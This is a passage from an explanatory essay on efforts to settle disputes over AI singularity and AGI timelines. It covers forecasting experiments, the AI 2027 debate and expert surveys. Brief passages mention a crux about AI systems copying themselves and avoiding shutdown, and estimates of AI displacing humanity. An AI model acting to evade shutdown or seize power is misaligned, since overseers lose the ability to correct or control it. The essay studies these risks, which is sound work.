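The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* tried a larger format, in which philosophers, AI researchers, scientists and writers would comment on Chalmers's article and he would reply. Chalmers and the guest editor, Awret, had agreed on the plan at a party after a 2010 conference in Tucson.

By Chalmers's count, four of the 26 commentaries firmly endorsed a singularity, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholly sceptical. The remaining one, by the philosopher Richard Brown, was about consciousness.

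Chalmers had wanted opponents to say which premise they rejected, and he said he had partly achieved this. Of the seven firm sceptics, only Selmer Bringsjord, the AI researcher Drew McDermott and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky engaged with the premises in detail. None of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis, although the argument depends on it. McDermott came closest when he objected that the improvements might shrink towards a limit. Chalmers replied that this gave no reason to think machines would fall short of the minimum improvement his argument requires.

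All seven sceptics wrote mainly about whether a singularity, or AI itself, would happen. Only four of the fifteen sympathetic commentaries focused on that question. The rest were about subjects such as uploading, consciousness and how to keep the machines safe, so most sympathisers did not address the sceptics' question.

The labels also hid some agreement. Chalmers counted Hanson as a mild sceptic, but Awret reports that Hanson accepted all three premises. Hanson wanted people to track the abilities of groups of minds working together instead of those of single systems, which is close to what he had told Yudkowsky.

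Chalmers came to rely a little less on his argument from evolution after reading Plotnitsky, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Some contributors also proposed policies. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building a mildly superhuman "AI Nanny" to delay a singularity until people knew how to handle one, and Hanson suggested legally binding contracts with the machines. The format had no stage for sceptics and sympathisers to look for a policy both would accept.

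### A book with a rebuttal after each essay

Eden and his colleagues began with conference sessions in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010. No participant argued for ignoring the risks of AI, and the organisers concluded that a proper debate had not yet happened. They then invited experts with opposing views to write for a book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, and asked known critics to write a short rebuttal to each essay. The book includes Bringsjord's comparison of the singularity with miracles, followed by Vinge's reply.

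This design makes it hard to ignore an objection, and Eden considered the rebuttals a crucial contribution. Most of the conclusions in his 2016 report on the project clear up misunderstandings. For example, he found that serious writers worry about machines that are indifferent to people, not machines that hate them, a distinction that would have helped Searle when he reviewed Bostrom.

Eden also concluded that the debate "has barely begun". He left three questions open: whether people can control AI, whether superintelligence will come from machines or from enhanced humans, and whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent. This is a modest result after seven years. Eden wrote the report to refute arguments that people had used to dismiss concern about AI, so he was not neutral. The contributors did not give probabilities before and after the rebuttals, so nobody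 can tell whether the rebuttals changed their minds.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI specialists thought extinction from AI this century was much more likely than superforecasters did. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records at predicting world events. Neither group persuaded the other, so the institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find tests of their disagreement.

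*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. The eleven "concerned" participants were all specialists, and the eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. For eight weeks in 2023 they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

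| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, including extinction, a halved population or very low well-being | 30% | 40% |
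| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups' estimates hardly converged, and some of the changes had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started getting from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also searched for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer would change one person's estimate and, separately, by how much it would change the gap between two people's estimates. One of the best questions for closing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond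 to demonstrations, while a no would reassure the concerned group. But for a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 per cent.

The other strong questions tended to matter to only one side. The concerned group cared most about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Popular topics, such as the near-term economic effects of AI, were weak cruxes for both. Each group also said it would learn a lot if its own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if those peers have relevant knowledge, but it doesn't help if everyone is waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

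The table also shows that both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans at most cognitive work this century, so they were not divided over the nature of mind. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, what goals it would have, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

Fogelin's theory explains part of the result, because the two groups disagreed about what counts as a good reason, which is the kind of disagreement he had in mind. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

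But it can still be argued productively. Someone could collect old forecasts that relied on long chains of theory and check how often they came true. The groups also accepted the same definitions, summarised each other's arguments well and named evidence that would shift their views. Their main difficulty seems to be that most of the evidence will arrive after 2030.

Such results are common in adversarial collaborations. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in such collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers. One said that their studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. A collaboration can therefore be worthwhile even if nobody changes sides, although a policymaker who needs a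 single probability will still have two different estimates.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 two groups published widely read, opposing accounts of the future of AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

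The two camps argued in public first. Kokotajlo debated Narayanan on a podcast in June (Bankless, *AI Debate*, 2025), and there were further debates with Kapoor. In July, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a statement of the two camps' common ground, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

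It contains eleven points of agreement. Both camps thought that AI systems might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can do, but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* camp only barely agreed, since its members' median dates were then 2030, 2033 and 2035.

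Both camps made these predictions, so observation can count against the predictions but can't easily show which camp is right. For example, both thought AI systems might master ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the leading models scored about half a per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and that one had reached 30.2 per cent by July. Scores have risen further since. The camps disagree about how much such scores reveal about real work, so each can interpret the rise to fit its own view.

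The two sides came close to a double crux. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives and people deploy it within the next decade. *AI 2027* considers this more likely than not. But the answer may come too late, since governments would want to prepare for strong AGI before it arrives. AI systems that improve themselves would be an earlier sign. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such systems appear, although they expect slow feedback from the real world to limit what self-improvement achieves.

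Some remarks from both sides resemble Fogelin's account of deep disagreement. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the *AI 2027* camp, calls the main disagreement "paradigmatic" and offers the group's entire body of work as its strongest reply. According to daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the disagreement to different assumptions about cause and effect in technology and society. But opponents who can name an event that would prove them wrong still share some standards.

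The statement is most useful as an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measures without agreeing on the underlying theory. Both camps want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Neither wants current AI systems to control critical infrastructure. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one, although only one camp expects an explosion. They still disagree about what would keep very capable systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on several kinds of control, while the other camp expects most of these to fail unless the systems have the right goals.

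There is little sign that the exchange changed anyone's forecast. *AI 2027* had moved its dates later since April, but attributed this to events and a better model. In June 2026, Kapoor and Kokotajlo appeared on stage together and still presented what Hard Fork (2026) called "differing visions".

| Attempt | Identified the disputed premise? | Produced a claim that could fail? | Changed an estimate? | Informed a decision? |
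|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky | Yes, whether an explosion would be local | Mostly about the distant future | No sign of it | Not directly |
| 2012 symposium | For some of the sceptics | Rarely | Chalmers trusted one argument less | No |
| *Singularity Hypotheses* | It clarified definitions more than premises | Rarely | Nobody measured it | Only by clearing up misunderstandings |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Yes, several | Yes, by 2030 | Slightly | It suggests which evaluations are worth funding |
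| *Common Ground* | Yes, what limits the pace of progress | Yes, but both camps made the same predictions | No sign of it | Yes, through shared policies |

### Attempts in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped start CRUX, a project that tests AI systems on long, realistic tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's first test, in which an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention.

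The next test bears directly on the singularity. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main research question from each of two unpublished AI papers. They gave an agent six days and $3,000 of credit for running the model, plus computing power for experiments, and asked each paper's authors to review the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tended to respond to criticism by adding caveats when they should have started again.

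Some members of the core team had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement was imminent. The team disclosed this and worked with co-authors who had different expectations. Twelve of them made predictions beforehand. According to MINT Research, their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck in engineering errors, but the agents did not. The co-authors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or committed too early.

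Two papers are a small sample, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models. But the team may have chosen the right subject. A reader of *Common Ground* had asked the *AI 2027* authors whether an intelligence explosion could start if machines did the engineering-heavy 70 per cent of AI research while people supplied the creative ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found something like that division of abilities, though they concede that the skills they tested may not be the ones that matter for faster progress. To turn such an experiment into a crux, people from both camps would have to say beforehand how much each result would change their estimate of an explosion. No *AI 2027* author took part in this experiment, though the team says it wants adversarial collaborators.

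Some audiences change their minds much more easily. At a Harvard event on AI and existential risk, members of the public heard a talk and a two-sided conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the risk, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least. This may help explain why estimates changed so little in the forecasting experiment, whose participants had probably already considered the familiar arguments. A changed estimate is weak evidence of a good debate unless people can say what changed it, because a good speaker can persuade an audience as much as a good argument can.

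Other attempts this year looked for common ground on policy. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs a way to live with AI that leaves people with meaningful agency, and enough stability between rival powers to develop that way of living. Few people would reject either aim, but people who accept both could still disagree about every treaty or law that might achieve them.

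The opposite risk with a short public statement is that it includes a claim some potential supporters reject. "We Must Act Now" is only four sentences long, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it in July (Görgen, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, 2026). It called for immediate preparation for a transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and far faster (CMS, *‘We Must Act Now’*, 2026). The Geek Way's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* accepts that AI will transform the economy but objects to the claim about speed.

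"Pacing the Frontier", a statement published two weeks later by employees of AI companies, required less agreement about the future. It warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow that work. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely could sign it, because having ways to slow down does not commit anyone to using them. MINT Research counted 1,319 signatories by the end of July.

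## How views about the mind change forecasts of human-level machine intelligence

A government that wants to be able to slow AI research has to judge how soon it might need to. That depends partly on when machines will reach human-level intelligence, and a forecaster's view of the mind can affect their estimate of that date in three ways.

First, a view about the mind can rule out human-level machine intelligence. Someone who agrees with Lucas and Penrose that no algorithm can match human mathematics will give an ordinary computer almost no chance of doing so by any date. Second, it can change which technical approach the forecaster expects to work. Someone who thinks, as Dreyfus did, that intelligence needs a body will watch robots more closely than language models, and may expect a longer wait. Third, it can change what the forecaster counts as success. Searle could have watched a machine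 do every job as well as a person and still denied that it had human-level intelligence, because he thought running a program was not enough for understanding.

### A worked forecast

Suppose Ann and Ben each estimate the chance that human-level machine intelligence will arrive by 2050. Both think exactly one of three views of the mind is true, but neither is sure which. All the numbers here are invented.

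| View of the mind | Chance of success by 2050 if the view is true | Ann's confidence in it | Ben's confidence in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Machines can match human behaviour without understanding | 60% | 25% | 40% |
| Machines cannot reproduce every human ability | 5% | 5% | 40% |

The last view leaves a 5 per cent chance of success because the abilities that machines lack might not matter for the test.

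If success means only matching what people do, each forecaster multiplies the chance in each row by their confidence in that view and adds up the results:

- Ann: (0.70 × 60) + (0.25 × 60) + (0.05 × 5) = about 57 per cent
- Ben: (0.20 × 60) + (0.40 × 60) + (0.40 × 5) = 38 per cent

If success also requires understanding, the middle row contributes nothing, so Ann's forecast falls to about 42 per cent and Ben's to 14.

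Changing the definition moves Ben's forecast by 24 percentage points. If he had kept the behavioural definition and adopted all of Ann's views about the mind, it would have moved by only 19. If he starts with the stricter definition, which requires understanding, adopting Ann's views would raise his forecast by 28 points, compared with 24 for dropping that requirement. Views about the mind therefore change forecasts most for people whose definition already requires understanding.

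Under the behavioural definition, the whole difference between Ann's and Ben's forecasts comes from the last row. If Searle persuaded Ann to give up functionalism and accept that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding, her forecast would stay at 57 per cent. If she and Ben want to narrow the gap, they should discuss which abilities machines can't reproduce rather than the Chinese Room.

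The example assumes that the first two views imply the same technical path. If people who doubt that machines can understand also expect a slower path, the chance in the middle row might be 40 per cent instead of 60. Ann's behavioural forecast would then be about 52 per cent and Ben's 30.

If machines match human behaviour by 2050, Ben should also revise his views about the mind. His confidence that machines cannot reproduce every human ability should fall from 40 per cent to about 5. His confidence in functionalism should rise to 32 per cent, and his confidence in behaviour without understanding to 63. He would still think behaviour without understanding twice as likely as functionalism, as he did before.

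### Philosophers and AGI researchers

Real forecasters differ less than Ann and Ben, at least in the survey that comes closest to comparing people like them. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report asking four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would match or beat a typical person in most professions. They deliberately chose this behavioural definition and avoided terms such as "singularity" that people might associate with a particular camp.

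One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI at which Dreyfus gave a keynote speech. Its members were mostly theorists and often critical of claims that progress would be easy. Another group came from two conferences on AGI. Most did technical work, and they wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. The other groups were a Greek professional association and the hundred most cited authors in AI.

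| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median year for a 90% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| Most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |

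The philosophy group's median date for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was only eight years later than the AGI group's. The two groups disagreed far more about what would happen next. The AGI group thought superintelligence would very probably follow within thirty years, and the philosophy group was much less sure. But the most cited authors, who mostly did technical work, were even less sure than the philosophy group. The AGI group, whose members had come together to work on AGI, was the unusual one, so an interest in philosophy probably doesn't explain the difference.

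The medians leave out some of the strongest doubters. Müller and Bostrom let people tick "never" instead of giving a year, and 4 per cent did so for the 50 per cent chance and 16.5 per cent for the 90 per cent chance. They excluded these answers from the averages, and their tables don't show how many came from each group. If most came from the philosophy group, it was more sceptical than its median suggests. Earlier in the survey, almost 18 per cent said that no research method would ever contribute to human-level machine intelligence. Most of these people must then have given a year for the 50 per cent chance or left the question blank, so it is hard to know what they meant.

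Far more people answered "never" when asked about the whole of human intelligence than when asked about professions. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 per cent chose "never" and another 41 per cent chose more than fifty years. Someone who thinks that emotion or consciousness is part of intelligence has a reason to answer "never" to this question, but much less reason to give that answer about professions. The two audiences were different, so the wording may explain only part of the contrast.

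A small survey from 2009 avoids that problem because the same 21 people, all at an AGI conference, gave dates for several achievements. They gave machines an even chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. So people who largely agree about what machines will be able to do could still give dates fifteen years apart for human-level intelligence because they chose different tests for it.

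### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, using two definitions that ought to give similar dates. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

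The first three rows below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), and the last comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report.

| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
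| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In every survey, the forecast dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job have been more than half a century apart. Yet a job consists largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Searle's argument gives no reason to expect a difference either, because both definitions are purely behavioural.

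Grace and her colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last for machines to take over. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people of difficulties they had overlooked. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may have thought that occupations involve physical work and tasks do not, or may have given a date for adoption despite the instructions.

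That last mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey question ruled this out. If specialists who study forecasts can misread the question, busy researchers answering the survey probably did too.

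The jobs people named suggest that ideas about feeling or empathy were not the main reason for the late dates. Computing and mathematics was the largest category, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Arts, entertainment, sport and media came fifth with 39.

The wording of the question also changes forecasts. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave half the people three probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half three years and asked for the probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away. People were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups presumably held much the same views about the mind. The 17-year gap between them is about twice the eight-year gap between Müller and Bostrom's philosophers and AGI researchers.

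The gap by background was also larger than those eight years. People whose first degree was from Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years sooner than everyone else did. The gap might reflect different ideas about minds, but it could just as well reflect optimism about technology or the kind of AI people work on in different places.

Newspapers and policymakers mostly see the earlier set of dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds evidence that people have reported the dates for tasks far more widely than the dates for occupations, and recommends combining both answers. This would at least show how uncertain the researchers are, although an average of 2042 and 2098 might not match what anybody believes about either question.

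Grace and colleagues also asked about an intelligence explosion, and again the answers depended on the wording, so the survey can be cited for or against the claim that experts expect one. They described an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. They also asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions after it could do every task. The median answer was 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty.

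### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts. In April and May 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80 per cent in both groups. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

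The 2050 date applies only if the panel eventually agrees. On that condition, experts gave a 25 per cent chance of agreement by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80 per cent chance that the panel ever agrees gives rough overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 per cent, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent sometime between 2050 and 2065. People who think AGI is impossible affect the 80 per cent but can hardly affect the 2050 date. Quoting only the date therefore leaves out their view, much as Müller and Bostrom's averages left out the people who ticked "never".

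The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote to the institute's article gives another definition: a system that outperforms the best human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The difference is confusing because beating the best human at a task can be much harder than beating nine professionals out of ten.

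The institute's test is easier than AI Impacts' test of every task in two respects, because it leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost more than people. But the institute's experts gave a later date than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in late 2024. The institute's test requires most of a panel to agree, which might add some delay. The dates also likely differ because AI Impacts surveyed only published AI researchers, while the institute's experts include economists and policy researchers.

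Asking people to forecast how a panel will vote also weakens the connection between their forecasts and their views about the mind. A biological naturalist on the panel might believe that no program is ever intelligent in the full sense, but still forecast a yes vote because she expects the other members to be impressed.

The institute had already had trouble with forecasts of this kind. In an earlier wave, it reported that a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030 had a 23 per cent chance. A comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records that, after critics objected, the institute corrected this to say that the average expert thought 23 per cent of panellists would choose that scenario as the closest match. These claims differ because someone could be certain both that 23 per cent of the panel will choose a scenario and that the other 77 per cent will be right to reject it.

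### Views of the mind and dates in the same people

To find out whether views about the mind affect predicted dates, researchers would need to ask the same people about both, but none of these forecasting surveys seems to have done so. Müller and Bostrom came closest by asking which research approaches would contribute most to human-level machines. They wanted to see, for example, whether people who considered embodied systems crucial would predict later dates, but found no relevant correlation between preferred approaches and predicted dates.

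This is weak evidence against the second route, in which a view of the mind changes the expected path and so the date. About 59 people chose embodied systems, and the dates given for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence had a standard deviation of 153 years, mainly because a few people gave dates very far in the future. With that much variation, the average dates of people who did and did not choose embodied systems could differ by almost fifty years through chance alone. A preferred research approach is also a poor guide to someone's philosophy, since a functionalist and a biological naturalist could both think robots are the best way to build a capable machine.

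Two 2025 surveys, one by Caviola and Saad on digital minds and the other by Dreksler and colleagues on machine experience, concern when machines might have experiences. Forecasters have to keep this separate from human-level performance, because a late date for machine experience is not evidence that capable machines will arrive late.

A small poll from October 2026 illustrates the three routes, although the published results don't link people's answers to different questions. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), only 3.9 per cent, or four people, said that nobody could ever build one, while 22.3 per cent said it already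 exists. Those who said it exists have presumably used the same kinds of systems as their colleagues, so at least some of the disagreement must be about what counts as AGI.

Of the 103 researchers, 54 thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. These add up to 122, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. A view of the mind that makes someone doubt current methods may therefore change how they expect AGI to be achieved without much changing when they expect it.

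### Fisher and Severini's argument

The political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini argue that technical knowledge cannot settle disputes about AGI. Their *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) divides the participants into transformationalists, who think AI will transform society, and sceptics, who doubt that it can or will. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom think it is only likely. Weak sceptics make their own, less dramatic long-range forecasts, while strong sceptics think nobody can usefully make such forecasts.

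Fisher and Severini trace the division to three questions that they think science cannot answer:

1. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it?
2. How far ahead can people sensibly predict technology?
3. Will technological growth speed up, stay steady or slow down?

Only the first question is about the mind, and Fisher and Severini's answer to it conflates two of the routes. They present Searle as holding that non-biological intelligence is impossible, so machines could never have an intelligence explosion of their own. But Searle's argument limits what machines can understand, not what they can do, so it does not rule out machines that design better machines.

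The second question can matter much more than views about the mind. Fisher and Severini count Margaret Boden as a strong sceptic because she thinks predictions should focus on the short and medium term, although she sees no obstacle in principle to superhuman AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu similarly limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years. Either could doubt a date like 2045 without denying that machines could think.

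Fisher and Severini illustrate the third question with a long argument between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil thinks that when one technology levels off, another takes over, so overall growth remains exponential. Modis thinks such growth follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the two can look at the same data and disagree about whether growth will flatten soon. Modis's curves are not always reliable. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put the present American figure at about 92 per cent.

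This is good evidence that assumptions about history affect forecasts, but it doesn't show that they matter more than technical evidence. Fisher and Severini analyse what prominent people have written and have no data on how assumptions correlate with the dates people forecast in a larger group.

The AI Impacts surveys allow a rough test. The forecast date for machines doing every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after companies had released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several rivals. Researchers are unlikely to have changed their philosophy of history that much in a year, so the new systems, or the excitement around them, must have had a large effect. The surveys sampled different people, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the conferences they added in 2023 held similar opinions to the rest.

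Fisher and Severini could reply that people with different assumptions will still draw different conclusions from the same new system. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues agree to some extent, writing that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines even when they use the same definitions. The report reviews other work, and language models drafted most of its text under human direction, so it is more useful as a summary of the field than as independent evidence. The disagreement it describes could also have another explanation, because two engineers with the same view of the mind and of history might disagree about how much they can learn from a test score.

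### Who answers surveys

Fisher and Severini also argue that surveys make transformationalist assumptions look like scientific results. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about dates and relied on expert surveys. But people who don't think AGI is a meaningful subject probably won't agree to estimate when it will arrive, so the surveys partly measure a belief that respondents already held.

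Dreyfus, the clearest example, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey and told them that even formulating such a questionnaire "is biased and is a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom also worried about bias, so they randomly chose 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to do so. Three agreed. Two of them expected human-level machines earlier than was typical of their group, and the third gave a date between the group's median and mean. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that the people who had not replied would have given later dates, but 25 of the 28 still did not respond.

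Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 per cent of the replies came from conferences that the survey's authors had run. This is true, but that figure includes 43 people from the philosophy conference, where sceptics were common. The AGI conferences supplied 42 per cent of the replies. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) makes the narrower and stronger point that AGI researchers might be predisposed to expect AGI early. Leaving them out makes a modest difference, since the median year for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040 for all respondents and between 2048 and 2050 in each of the other groups.

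The more serious problem is that nobody knows what non-respondents think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all AI researchers take human-level machines seriously and half think the idea is silly. If 16 per cent of the believers and 4 per cent of the doubters answer a survey, believers make up 80 per cent of the replies. The overall response rate is 10 per cent, the same as in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for non-response bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups they compared, but believers and doubters within the same group could still have responded at different rates.

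The 2024 survey may also be biased toward later dates. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in it, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These researchers may well expect earlier dates than those in universities.

### Other explanations for a correlation

If a future survey found that functionalists expect human-level machines much sooner than biological naturalists do, this would not show that functionalism caused the earlier dates, because something else might cause both. Someone who joins an AGI research group when young may adopt both its philosophy and its timelines. Temperament might also influence both. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton attributed the split between optimists and pessimists about AI to mood, and called himself "mildly depressed". Hinton was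 talking about whether AI will turn out well, but mood could also affect how soon people expect human-level machines.

A survey can show a correlation between views of the mind and forecasts of human-level machine intelligence even if the two are unrelated among researchers in general. This would happen if the only people who answered were functionalists and people with a definite late date to defend. Every biological naturalist who replied would then have a late date, while the functionalists' dates would vary. A reader would wrongly conclude that biological naturalism makes people expect a longer wait.

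People may also choose a view of the mind because it supports the date they would like. An engineer who has spent a career trying to build AGI has a reason to favor functionalism, and a writer who dreads competing with machines has a reason to favor Searle's view. AI researchers most often named computing and mathematics, their own field, as the last work that machines would take over, which could reflect vanity or the fact that they know the difficulties of that work best. It is a mistake to suspect only opponents of motivated reasoning, since researchers can gain money or reputation from forecasting either early or late dates.

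*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 49 researchers who gave dates in AI Impacts' 2016 survey did so again in 2019, and that their forecasts of high-level machine intelligence had not changed significantly. A settled view of the mind could explain this stability, but so could loyalty to a group or to one's own earlier answer. The sample may also have been too small to detect a real change.

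A better survey could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers would first ask people about the mind, then ask a random half of them to forecast when machines will match human behaviour and the other half to forecast when machines will also understand. If views of the mind affect forecasts by changing what counts as success, functionalists and biological naturalists should differ much more when the definition includes understanding, as Ann and Ben do. If both the views and the dates come from temperament or from belonging to a group, the difference should be about the same with either definition. To look for motivated reasoning, researchers could describe a machine that meets someone's definition and see whether that person asks for a stricter one. Random assignment wouldn't bring in people who refuse to answer questions about AGI, but researchers could put these questions near the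 end of a survey about something else.

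## Whether the parties can agree on what counts as human-level intelligence

OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, declared that the AGI era had begun. OpenAI based this on a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions mentioned in *Common Ground*. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the games, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* the same day, calling the results a major milestone but adding that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Both organisations were looking at the same results, so they may have disagreed only about what "AGI" means.

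### A test for verbal disputes

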